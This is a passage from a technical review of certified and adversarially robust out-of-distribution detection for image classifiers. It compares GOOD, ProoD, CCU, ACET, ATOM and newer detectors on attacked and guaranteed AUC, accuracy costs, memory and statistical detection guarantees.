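| ACET | 90.7% → 74.5% | 96.6% → 88.0% | 99.7% → 98.9% |

An AUC of 11.0% means that an attacked outlier gets higher confidence than a random test image in 89% of pairs. Outlier exposure has an AUC eight points higher than the ordinary network without an attack, but two points lower with one. For every classifier in the table except ACET, house numbers are easier to detect than CIFAR-100 photographs before the attack and harder to detect after it. A house-number classifier trained with outlier exposure was more robust. An attack at three times the radius lowered its AUC on CIFAR-100 photographs from 100.0% to 60.2%.

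### Why flat outputs look robust

Gradient attacks only make progress where the gradient is nonzero. This is usually the case around a normal photograph, because a classifier with good accuracy is unlikely to have constant output all around it. However, methods such as GOOD and ACET train the output to be constant around outliers. Where the gradient is exactly zero, the attack stays at its starting point, even when a high-confidence image lies elsewhere in the ball.

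Suppose a classifier of 28 × 28 grey images has equal logits around some outlier, except that one hidden unit turns on when the average pixel value rises by more than 0.2 and makes one class's logit much higher than the rest. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3, so brightening the whole image by 0.3 gives high confidence. But the gradient at the outlier is zero, so a gradient attack that starts there does not move, even after 500 steps. Starting from random changes does not help either, because some pixels become brighter and others darker, and the average typically moves by only about 0.006, less than a thirtieth of what is needed.

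The choice of starting points therefore matters. On MNIST, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the usual random starts often landed in regions where GOOD's output was completely flat, so they added starts close to the original image and starts with increased contrast. They also reused the most successful images from attacks on other models. Without these reused images, CEDA, a close relative of outlier exposure that penalises the logarithm of the confidence on outliers, would have appeared much more robust than it is. They warn that their results may still overestimate the robustness of some methods.

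Meinke and colleagues used a similar mix of starting points and added a search that needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can continue where gradients are zero. The search can still miss a small region of high confidence in a ball where confidence is otherwise flat.

### ACET and ATOM tested again

*ATOM* (2020) introduced a training method that combines attacks with selecting the most informative outliers. It reported large gains over ACET under attack, including a 53.9% lower false positive rate on CIFAR-10. According to Meinke and colleagues, the paper claimed nearly perfect AAUCs for both methods at radius 8/255 (about 0.031). They attacked the released models again at the smaller radius of 0.01.

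| Released model | AUC, other CIFAR dataset | AAUC, other CIFAR dataset | AUC, SVHN | AAUC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 14.4% | 99.6% | 8.6% |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 80.5% | 95.3% | 87.6% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 64.3% | 0.2% | 93.6% | 0.2% |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 0.2% | 90.2% | 0.0% |

Three of the four models had almost no robustness on these outliers. The ball of radius 0.01 lies inside the ball of radius 8/255 with the same centre, so every failure at 0.01 is also a failure at 8/255. The original evaluation had missed these inputs in the larger ball, which is about three times as wide.

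The released CIFAR-10 version of ACET largely withstood the new attacks. Its AAUC on CIFAR-100 photographs was 80.5%, compared with 4.0% for the version that Meinke and colleagues retrained for their main comparison. Their statement that the released models did even worse than the retrained ones is therefore wrong for ACET on CIFAR-10. In retraining, they changed the architecture, the training outliers and the radius, and they report that training either method sometimes produces almost no robustness.

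Measured robustness can also depend heavily on the test images. A retrained CIFAR-10 version of ATOM had an AUC under attack of 98.4% on shrunken scene photographs from the LSUN collection, but only 12.1% on crops from the same collection. Even on new images from the source of its training outliers, its AUC under attack was only 22.3%.

### The gap between attack and certificate

For methods with certificates, a smaller difference between the AAUC and the GAUC means the worst case is known more precisely. Meinke and colleagues' main comparison on CIFAR-10, at radius 0.01, gives these differences in percentage points.

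| Outliers | ProoD | GOOD-80 | GOOD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| SVHN | 0.8 | 33.4 | 1.4 |
| LSUN classrooms | 1.4 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| Smooth noise | 0.6 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

For LSUN classrooms, ProoD has a certified AUC of 58.3% and an attacked AUC of 59.7%. The true worst-case AUC lies between these figures, so a stronger attack or a tighter proof could move either one by at most 1.4 points. The small gap suggests that attacks can make the classifier almost fully confident, which is the worst case that ProoD's certificate allows for.

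A small gap between the attacked and certified AUCs can also confirm that a detector fails under attack. For ProoD on CIFAR-100 with smooth noise as the outliers, both are 9.0%, so the worst-case AUC is known almost exactly and is far below chance.

GOOD-80's wider gaps could come from loose bounds, weak attacks or both. Meinke and colleagues suspect weak attacks, because an attack on GOOD has to raise what is essentially a random class, while an attack on ProoD's discriminator only has to raise a single logit. Two tests of the released GOOD-80 model support this explanation. With CIFAR-100 photographs at radius 0.01, the certified AUC is about 42%. Bitterwolf and colleagues' attack lowered the AUC to 48.2%, but the later attack by Meinke and colleagues lowered it only to 63.9%. The later attack therefore missed many high-confidence images that the earlier one had found, and about 15 points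 of its gap come from a weak search. Each test used 1,000 photographs, too many for chance in the selection to explain such a difference.

ProoD's gaps between certified and attacked AUC are large for some kinds of outlier. For uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the certified AUC is 35.0% and the attacked AUC is 94.7%. The discriminator alone has a certified and an attacked AUC of 46.7%, so its bounds do not cause the gap. The gap arises because the attack fails to make the classifier confident. Either the classifier stays unsure throughout these balls and the certificate does not reflect this, or a stronger attack would succeed. Meinke and colleagues consider a stronger attack plausible.

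The AUC can also make a detector look better than it would be in use, where an operator has to choose a threshold. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, ProoD accepted 99.7% of attacked CIFAR-100 photographs, outlier exposure accepted 99.9%, and GOOD-80 accepted 84.8%. ProoD had an AAUC of 46.8% for these photographs, yet it gave almost no protection at this commonly used threshold.

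### Larger radii and newer detectors

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2022) tested earlier defences on CIFAR-10 against attacks with radii up to 8/255. The attacks lowered the scores of normal images and raised those of outliers. At the largest radius, almost all the defences did worse than random guessing. This test is harder than the AAUC, which leaves normal images unchanged.

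Azizmalayeri and colleagues trace the earlier optimistic results partly to small radii, such as 1/255, and partly to attacks with the wrong target. Some evaluations had attacked the classifier's label and then measured the detector. An attack that turns 90% for "dog" into 90% for "cat" changes the label but not the confidence, so a detector based on confidence appears unaffected. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detection score instead.

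The same paper proposes ATD, which trains a discriminator on features from a network that already resists attacks on labels. The discriminator learns from real outliers and from artificial ones that a second network generates. ATD clearly outperformed the earlier methods in the paper's tests, but it has no certificate, so its results depend on the strength of the attack. In a two-dimensional example, training against attacks on outliers pulled the decision boundary closer to the normal data, which made outliers harder to disguise but normal inputs easier to push across the boundary.

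Newer detectors for already trained networks have similar weaknesses. Stoica and colleagues (2026) tested PRO, the 2025 detector that searches around each input for the lowest score. The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10 with GEN as the underlying score.

| Attack | Radius | GEN alone | PRO with GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising outlier scores | 2/255 | 56.9% | 73.0% |
| Raising outlier scores | 4/255 | 24.1% | 41.3% |
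| Raising outlier scores | 8/255 | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Lowering normal scores | 8/255 | 26.0% | 56.0% |

At radius 8/255, PRO adds 30 points when the attacker lowers the scores of normal images, but only 7 when the attacker raises those of outliers. Stoica and colleagues attribute such differences to PRO's search, which only lowers scores. At radius 2/255, however, PRO adds more against raised outlier scores (16 points) than against lowered normal scores (10 points). On CIFAR-100, PRO gave no protection against raised outlier scores at radius 4/255, where the AUC was 22.8% with PRO and 23.3% with GEN alone. The attacks targeted the underlying score, so one aimed at PRO itself might do more damage.

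Stoica and colleagues also attacked their own detector, ROSS, without using gradients, and report that these attacks could not reliably degrade its score at radii up to 8/255. But their gradient attack on GEN had lowered the AUC of ROSS by about 30 points at 8/255, so the gradient-free search missed many damaging images within that radius.

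## What the guarantees cost in accuracy and detection

A certified classifier may misclassify more normal inputs, miss more unaltered outliers, give normal inputs low confidence, or need more memory and computing time, all of which limit the certificate's value. These drawbacks are hard to compare across papers because a different network or set of training outliers can change the results more than a certificate does. For example, a normally trained CIFAR-10 network has 95.0% accuracy in Meinke and colleagues' experiments but 90.1% in Bitterwolf and colleagues'. A fair comparison therefore uses the same network and training outliers.

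### CCU with ten classes and with a hundred

Meinke and Hein write that CCU provides its guarantees "without loss in test accuracy or OOD performance". Their results support this better for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100. The three models in the table all use an 18-layer residual network, and the last two use Tiny Images as training outliers. For the AUC columns, the outliers are images from the other CIFAR dataset.

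| Model | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.6% | 87.3% | 23.3% | 78.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 4.7% | 95.3% | 24.7% | 81.6% |
| CCU | 5.8% | 94.2% | 25.9% | 80.2% |

On CIFAR-10, CCU makes 20 more errors than the ordinary network on 10,000 test images, which chance could easily explain. On CIFAR-100 it makes 260 more, about four times the standard error of the difference. Mixing cannot change the predicted class, so the extra errors must come from training. Outlier exposure makes 140 more errors than the ordinary network on CIFAR-100, so about half of CCU's extra errors there may come simply from training on outliers.

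CCU and outlier exposure, which use the same extra images, both detect outliers much better than the ordinary network. CCU's AUC is lower than outlier exposure's by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100 when the outliers come from the other CIFAR dataset, and by 1.4 and 2.4 points respectively when they are ImageNet photographs. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution, CCU's AUC is 7.7 points higher on smoothed noise, which the Gaussian mixtures can detect more easily than photographs.

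The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 may not be inherent in CCU. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained their own network with CCU, it reached 91.6% accuracy, the highest of all their models, compared with 90.1% for ordinary training and 90.7% for outlier exposure.

Using CCU's certificates to reject out-of-distribution inputs also means rejecting some in-distribution images. For CIFAR-10, CCU guarantees a confidence of at most 11% in certified balls around noise images. An operator who rejects every input with confidence at or below 11% is certain to reject everything in those balls, but will also reject the 5.29% of CIFAR-10 test images whose confidence is below that level. CCU might have misclassified some of these images anyway, and rejecting those does little harm. For CIFAR-100, where the limit is 1.1%, the operator would reject 1.30% of test images.

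### What GOOD gives up on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, GOOD mainly worsens ordinary outlier detection and barely changes accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues used the same network for all the models in the next table, and Tiny Images as the training outliers for every method that needs them. The number after GOOD is the percentage of training outliers that receive the certified loss. The guaranteed AUC is for radius 0.01.

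| Model | Accuracy | AUC, CIFAR-100 | GAUC, CIFAR-100 | AUC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.1% | 84.3% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 0.0% | 97.6% |
| GOOD-0 | 89.8% | 92.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| GOOD-40 | 89.5% | 89.6% | 24.8% | 95.4% |
| GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 42.3% | 94.0% |
| GOOD-90 | 90.2% | 81.7% | 49.6% | 91.4% |
| GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.2% | 75.5% |

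The first part of the guarantee reduces detection performance only slightly. Moving from GOOD-0 to GOOD-40 raises guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-100 outliers by 24.8 points and lowers ordinary AUC by 3.3. Moving from GOOD-40 to GOOD-80 raises guaranteed AUC by another 17.5 points and lowers ordinary AUC by 4.0. The last step, to GOOD-100, raises guaranteed AUC by 11.9 points and lowers ordinary AUC by 15.6. GOOD-100 is much worse at detecting unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs than an ordinary network trained without outliers.

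Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD-80 arguably the best compromise. Its AUC on these photographs is only 1.3 points above the ordinary network's, so it loses most of the improvement that outlier exposure brings. But its worst-case AUC is provably at least 42.3%, whereas an attack lowered outlier exposure's AUC to 11.0%. Outlier exposure is the better detector if nobody alters the outliers, so whether GOOD-80 is worthwhile depends on how likely someone is to alter them.

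### House numbers, digits and letters

The guarantees reduce accuracy and detection much less when normal images and outliers differ clearly. The next table compares GOOD-100 with outlier exposure, using the same network for both models in each row. The radius is 0.03 for SVHN and 0.3 for MNIST.

| In-distribution and outliers | Accuracy, outlier exposure | Accuracy, GOOD-100 | AUC, outlier exposure | AUC, GOOD-100 | GAUC, GOOD-100 |
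|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, CIFAR-100 photographs | 95.5% | 96.3% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 97.3% |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 photographs | 95.5% | 96.3% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, pictures of clothing | 99.4% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| MNIST, handwritten letters | 99.4% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 99.0% | 3.3% |

On SVHN, GOOD-100 loses less than half a point of AUC in exchange for a nearly perfect guarantee, and it is more accurate than outlier exposure. On synthetic smooth noise, its AUC is 96.7%, close to the 97.0% of outlier exposure, but the guarantee is only 73.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that house-number images and this noise may be smooth in similar ways.

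On MNIST, accuracy falls by 0.7 points, which more than doubles the share of misclassified digits, from 0.6% to 1.3%. Good detection of unaltered inputs does not ensure a strong guarantee. GOOD-100 separates unaltered letters from digits better than outlier exposure does, although it saw no letter dataset in training, but its guaranteed AUC on letters is only 3.3%. GOOD-95, which applies the certified loss to fewer outliers, raises this only to 5.6%. An attack lowered GOOD-100's AUC on letters to 53.8%, so its true worst case lies between 3.3% and 53.8%.

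### Confidence on normal images

A classifier can be accurate and still report confidences too low to be useful. If its confidences were reliable probabilities, their average would match its accuracy. The table compares average confidence with accuracy on CIFAR-10 for models from Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, again using one network and Tiny Images as training outliers.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference in points |
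|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.1% | 95.1% | +5.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 85.1% | −5.6 |
| CCU | 91.6% | 89.4% | −2.2 |
| ACET | 89.3% | 71.8% | −17.5 |
| GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 64.1% | −26.0 |
| GOOD-95 | 90.4% | 53.1% | −37.3 |

The ordinary network is overconfident even on normal images, and outlier exposure makes it underconfident by about the same amount. GOOD-80 is much more underconfident. It classifies nine out of ten photographs correctly, but its average confidence is less than two thirds. ACET is also underconfident, though less so than GOOD-80, and it provides no certificate.

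An operator could correct the underconfidence by multiplying all the logits by a constant, but this would also raise the certified bounds. If a photograph has 64.1% confidence and the other nine classes are equally likely, doubling its logits raises the confidence to 96.6%. Doubling the logits also raises an outlier's certified bound from 22.7% to 43.7%, if the limits on all its logit differences are equal. The photograph still ranks above the outlier, so rescaling can restore confidence without much effect on the guaranteed AUC. It would not recover the ordinary AUC that GOOD loses, because that loss comes from how GOOD ranks the inputs.

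GOOD-100 hardly has this problem on easier tasks. On SVHN, its average confidence is 91.5% and its accuracy is 96.3%. On MNIST, its average confidence is 98.4% and its accuracy is 98.7%.

### The price of a shallow network

Bitterwolf and colleagues report that GOOD has "almost no loss in accuracy", which is true compared with ordinary training of the same network. However, the choice of network limits accuracy. IBP's bounds become too loose in deep networks, so GOOD uses five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Even with ordinary training, this network reaches only 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

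Meinke and colleagues compared the released GOOD-80 model with an 18-layer residual network trained with outlier exposure. Both models were trained with Tiny Images. GOOD-80 had an accuracy of 90.1% and the residual network 95.5%, so GOOD-80 made more than twice as many errors. IBP training probably contributes little to this gap, since GOOD's network is no more accurate with ordinary training. The restriction to a shallow design is the more likely cause, although the two groups' training settings also differed. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of Bitterwolf and colleagues' paper listed the "inability to train with deeper models" among the limitations that the paper should state clearly.

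GOOD's training is also sensitive to changes in its settings. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with OpenImages in place of Tiny Images, accuracy was 87.4% for GOOD-80 and 87.0% for GOOD-100, about three points lower than for the released models. On CIFAR-100, GOOD's accuracy was below 25%, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary residual network, though settings designed for that dataset might raise it.

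Certifying labels lowers accuracy even more. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that IBP training for stable labels had reached only 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The networks differ, so the 19-point gap is only a rough guide to how much easier it is to certify outliers alone.

### ProoD on a standard network

ProoD uses a separate discriminator for certification, so its classifier does not need to be shallow. Meinke and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and outlier exposure on an 18-layer residual network, using OpenImages as the training outliers. The guaranteed AUCs are for radius 0.01.

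| In-distribution | Model | Accuracy | AUC, other CIFAR dataset | GAUC, other CIFAR dataset | AUC, SVHN | GAUC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 95.01% | 90.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 94.99% | 89.8% | 46.1% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary network | 77.38% | 77.7% | 0.0% | 81.9% | 0.0% |
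| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 77.25% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 77.16% | 76.6% | 17.3% | 91.5% | 19.7% |

ProoD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 differs from the ordinary network's by two images in 10,000. Its AUC on CIFAR-100 photographs is 1.3 points lower than that of outlier exposure and slightly lower than that of the ordinary network. ProoD did better at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, where it wrongly accepted 48.0% of these photographs, compared with 52.2% for outlier exposure and 56.3% for the ordinary network.

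The choice of training outliers matters more than the certificate. With Tiny Images instead of OpenImages as the training outliers, outlier exposure averaged an AUC of 96.1% and an accuracy of 95.56% on the same CIFAR-10 task over five training runs, while ProoD averaged 96.0% and 95.60%. The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.1 points for both. In this setting, adding the guarantee did not measurably reduce accuracy or detection.

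ProoD's results are less favourable on CIFAR-100. With Tiny Images as training outliers, its AUC for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs was 80.5%, 3.4 points below that of outlier exposure, and its accuracy was half a point lower. Meinke and colleagues chose the bias shift using images from the same source as the training outliers, and a shift that causes no loss on those images can still cause one on outliers from other sources.

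The Restricted ImageNet experiments used a 50-layer network, with the remaining ImageNet photographs as training outliers. ProoD had an accuracy of 97.25%, compared with 97.10% for outlier exposure and 96.34% for ordinary training. Its AUC equalled or exceeded that of outlier exposure on all four kinds of outlier. Its guaranteed AUC was 57.5% for flowers, 65.7% for cars and 67.4% for aircraft. ImageNet contains cars and aircraft, so the last two are not entirely new kinds of outlier. Flowers are harder to separate because some of the normal images show insects on flowers.

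The DISTRO paper, *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, reports a check by another group, which retrained the methods on an 18-layer residual network with 50,000 OpenImages photographs as outliers. ProoD reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.3% for ordinary training and 92.4% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 77.8%, 77.5% and 75.8%. ProoD's average AUC was 0.4 points below outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 points above it on CIFAR-100. These results support the claim that ProoD preserves accuracy, but they do not show that it improves it, because ProoD used its own training settings and the other two used those of a public benchmark.

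Training models to resist attacks without certifying them has reduced accuracy more. In Meinke and colleagues' comparison using OpenImages, the retrained ACET and ATOM models reached 93.4% and 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 they reached 73.0% and 68.3%, well below the ordinary network's 77.4%.

### Memory and training time

GOOD's certified network takes up 135 MB, compared with 11 MB for ProoD's discriminator. GOOD's network is shallow, but one fully connected layer links 65,536 values to 512 units and holds about 95% of the network's 35 million weights. ProoD's discriminator averages neighbouring values before its first fully connected layer, which links only 16,384 values to 128 units. The discriminator adds less than a third to the memory ProoD's classifier needs, and together they are less than half the size of GOOD's network.

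CCU's mixtures take little compute to evaluate, but its distance requires a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for CIFAR images. This matrix has 9.4 million entries, about three times the number of weights in the discriminator.

Training ProoD takes longer than outlier exposure. On one GPU, Meinke and colleagues needed about 16 hours for the CIFAR discriminator, including evaluation after every epoch, and 4 hours 20 minutes for the classifier. Choosing among seven bias shifts requires training seven classifiers, for a total of about 46 hours. An operator who knew the right shift in advance would need about 20 hours. A shorter discriminator schedule, which they consider sufficient, would reduce the time further. For Restricted ImageNet, the discriminator took 44 hours on one GPU, and each classifier took 15 hours on four larger GPUs.

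GOOD trains for 900 epochs on CIFAR-10, while most of the baselines in the same paper train for 420. ACET runs a 40-step attack on every training outlier, and Meinke and colleagues found that such training required too much computation to attempt on full-sized ImageNet images.

### Whether ProoD's guarantee is almost free

The title of Meinke and colleagues' paper describes provable robustness as "(Almost) for Free". This is justified for accuracy, since the largest loss in their comparisons is about half a point. ProoD also removes the restriction to shallow classifiers. With Tiny Images as training outliers, its guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-100 photographs is 41.9%, nearly the same as the 42.5% they measured for GOOD-80. Its accuracy is 5.3 points higher than GOOD-80's, and its ordinary AUC is 8.8 points higher.

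One drawback of the complete system is that its guarantee is weaker than the one the discriminator could give alone. The next table compares the two, using the models trained with OpenImages and, for Restricted ImageNet, with other ImageNet photographs.

| In-distribution and outliers | Bias shift | AUC, discriminator | AUC, ProoD | GAUC, discriminator | GAUC, ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 photographs | 3 | 62.9% | 89.8% | 57.1% | 46.1% |
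| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 photographs | 5 | 56.1% | 76.6% | 52.1% | 17.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet, flowers | 4 | 81.5% | 96.9% | 76.8% | 57.5% |

Adding the classifier greatly improves ordinary detection, but it lowers the guaranteed AUC by 11 points on CIFAR-10, 19 on Restricted ImageNet and 35 on CIFAR-100. The shift adds the same constant to every logit, so it cannot change how the discriminator alone ranks inputs. It changes the ranking only after mixing, when the classifier's confidence also counts.

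For example, if there are 100 classes and an outlier's limit was −2, a shift of 5 raises its certified bound from 12.8% to 95.3%. A normal photograph to which the classifier gives 90% confidence is then below that bound, so the pair of photograph and outlier no longer counts towards the guaranteed AUC.

This effect is probably strongest on CIFAR-100 because the shift is largest there and a classifier with 77% accuracy is less often highly confident. The guaranteed AUC of 17.3% is far below chance, and a better proof could hardly raise it, since an attack lowered the AUC to 17.4%. ProoD does not lose much accuracy or ordinary detection performance on CIFAR-100, but its guarantee still allows altered outliers to rank above normal photographs in more than four out of five pairs.

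## From certified balls to claims about unseen inputs

Suppose someone photographs an object that belongs to none of a classifier's classes, alters the photograph slightly and submits the result. If the certified bound around the original photograph is low, the altered copy gets low confidence, even if nobody has computed that bound. But the operator never sees the original, so cannot check its bound. The operator wants to know how often unlisted outliers will get high confidence, which cannot be determined from a certificate for one ball.

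The guaranteed AUC (GAUC) comes closer to a claim about unseen inputs because it averages over many outliers, but it is measured on a sample and guarantees nothing about the next input. For example, ProoD's GAUC of 46.1% for CIFAR-100 photographs comes from 1,000 of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the GAUC over all photographs from the same source is at least 42.2% with 95% confidence, but this bound does not apply to photographs from another source.

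### Outlier sets absent from training

The evidence for other sources is empirical and fairly encouraging. Meinke and colleagues trained ProoD's discriminator for the CIFAR datasets with OpenImages photographs as outliers, then computed GAUCs for held-out OpenImages photographs and eleven other outlier sets. The table shows some of these GAUCs at radius 0.01.

| Outliers | GAUC, CIFAR-10 model | GAUC, CIFAR-100 model |
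|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, held out | 47.7% | 18.6% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 82.2% | 28.5% |
| Places365 scenes | 58.7% | 23.6% |
| Textures | 57.6% | 16.8% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 46.1% | 17.3% |
| Smooth noise | 38.2% | 9.0% |
| Uniform noise | 35.0% | 12.1% |

For the CIFAR-10 model, eight of the eleven other sets have a higher GAUC than OpenImages. The guarantee therefore weakens little on new kinds of photograph, and its main weakness is that it is already low on OpenImages. But OpenImages is broad and probably contains scenes and textures much like those in the test sets. The two kinds of noise, which don't resemble photographs, have the lowest scores for both models.

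The choice of training outliers can greatly affect the GAUC. Replacing OpenImages with Tiny Images raises the GAUC of the discriminator alone on smooth noise from 49.7% to 71.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 26.4% to 63.8% for CIFAR-100. An operator who does not know what outliers to expect cannot tell which collection is better.

A small experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* suggests why. A network was trained to recognise keyboards, porcupines and an extra outlier class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with either training outlier. ProoD's discriminator learns from a far larger collection, but it also has to learn from examples how normal images differ from outliers.

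The certificates also extend somewhat beyond the training radius. At 8/255, about three times that radius, GAUC for CIFAR-100 photographs falls from 46.1% to 39.2% for ProoD and from 47.1% to 37.5% for the retrained GOOD-80. Even this larger ball is too small to include everyday changes, such as brightening a whole photograph by 5% of the pixel range or photographing the same chimpanzee again a second later.

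### A fair AUC with a useless threshold

The false positive rate is the share of outliers that the detector accepts at the common threshold that accepts 95% of normal test images. Its guaranteed version counts every outlier whose certified bound lies above the threshold. Meinke and colleagues report these rates in an appendix, again for radius 0.01.

| In-distribution and outliers | GAUC, ProoD | Accepted after attack, ProoD | Guaranteed rate, ProoD | Guaranteed rate, discriminator alone |
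|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 photographs | 46.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 53.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN classrooms | 58.3% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet, flowers | 57.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet, aircraft | 67.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 67.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet, cars | 65.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.7% |

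For aircraft, the GAUC of 67.4% is well above chance, but at this threshold ProoD guarantees rejection for none of the aircraft images. A tighter proof would not help, because the attack got every one of them accepted.

Both numbers can be true because the AUC compares the outliers with all normal images, while the threshold depends only on the least confident ones. Suppose every outlier has a certified bound of 0.90, and 33 of 100 normal images have confidence below 0.90. The GAUC is then 67%. A threshold that accepts 95 of the normal images has to lie below the sixth-lowest confidence, perhaps 0.60, so every outlier could pass. To be certain of rejecting the outliers, the operator would also have to reject 33 of the normal images.

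GOOD-80's guaranteed rate is also 100% on all four outlier sets tested with CIFAR-10, but the true worst-case rate is less clear. The attack got only 24.7% of LSUN classroom images accepted, so the true worst-case rate for that set is between 24.7% and 100%. GOOD-80's GAUC on the same set is 70.6%.

The discriminator that Meinke and colleagues trained has a non-trivial bound on this rate. Its guaranteed rate for cars is at most 63.7%, so at least 36.3% of the cars stay rejected under every permitted change. ProoD as a whole has no non-trivial bound, because the bias shift raises the certified bounds of the mixed output. In 2022, Meinke and colleagues concluded that no current method, including ProoD, could give non-trivial bounds on this rate, which is right for the complete classifiers they compared but not for the discriminator alone.

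An operator could keep the discriminator's guarantee by rejecting any input that fails either of two tests, a 95% threshold on the discriminator and a 95% threshold on ProoD's confidence. At least 36.3% of cars would then be guaranteed to be rejected, however an attacker altered them within the radius, and the confidence test would still reject nearly all unaltered cars. The system would accept at least 90% of normal images instead of 95%.

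An average over several metrics is even further from an error rate, and an operator cannot use it to set a threshold. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, for example, reports an average improvement over earlier methods of about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100 across all its detection metrics.

### Detection rates from a mixed sample

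Statistical methods can bound the error rate without certifying any ball. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) consider a biologist whose classifier sorts freshwater insects, some of them from species missing from the training set. The biologist has a clean collection of known species and an unlabelled field sample in which a share π of the insects belong to unknown species.

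Any anomaly detector can supply the scores, with higher scores for stranger insects. For a threshold s, let $F_0(s)$ be the share of known insects that score at most s, and let $F_m(s)$ be the same share for the field sample. The field sample is a mixture, so the share of unknown insects that score at most s, and therefore escape detection, is

$$F_a(s) = \frac{F_m(s) - (1-\pi)\,F_0(s)}{\pi}$$

If π is 0.2, and 76% of the field sample and 94% of the clean collection score below the threshold, then $F_a$ is (0.76 − 0.8 × 0.94)/0.2, or 4%. The detector therefore catches 96% of unknown insects, even though none of them have been labelled. The algorithm picks the highest threshold that keeps the estimated $F_a$ below a chosen miss rate q.

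Dividing by π magnifies sampling errors. If the 76% were really 77%, the miss rate would be 9% instead of 4%. The theorem therefore requires large samples. With probability at least 1 − α, the true miss rate is at most q + ε if the clean and mixed samples each contain more than

$$n = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\alpha}}\,\left(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\right)^2$$

examples. With q, ε and α all at 0.05, which guarantees a detection rate of 90%, the requirement grows quickly as outliers become rarer.

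| Share of outliers π | Examples needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 20% | 70,800 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 34.6 million |

Liu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with up to 10,000 examples per sample. The detection rate often fell short of its 95% target when samples were small and outliers were rare, but generally reached it otherwise.

If the operator knows only an upper limit on π, the guarantee still holds, provided that outliers do not tend to get lower anomaly scores than normal inputs, but the detector raises more false alarms. With a limit of 0.4 in the example above, the estimated miss rate at the same threshold would be 49%, so the algorithm would choose a much lower threshold and flag many more known insects. The theorem does not limit false alarms, so even a detector that assigns scores at random could meet the target by flagging nearly everything.

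This guarantee assumes that future outliers come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, rather than covering a specified region of inputs. The assumption fails if an attacker alters outliers or a new species appears after the sample was collected.

Ball certificates could partly solve this problem. The theorem works for any fixed score, so the score can be the certified upper bound on confidence in the ball around each input. The subtraction then estimates how many outliers have a certified bound above a given confidence level. If the operator accepts only inputs with confidence above that level, the method guarantees a detection rate even when an attacker changes each new outlier within the certified radius. The original outliers must still come from the sampled distribution. With ProoD's current bounds, the threshold would have to be so high that the system would reject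 a large share of normal images.

### Gaussian classes and Gaussian outliers

A more theoretical approach assumes a formula for the data. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, suppose that each class is a Gaussian cluster, in pixel space or in a network's features, and that the outliers form one more Gaussian. All the clusters have the same covariance. The detection score adds up one term per class,

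$$S(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-d(x,\mu_k)^2/2}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of class k and d is the distance scaled by the shared covariance. Under these assumptions, the score is proportional to the density of normal inputs.

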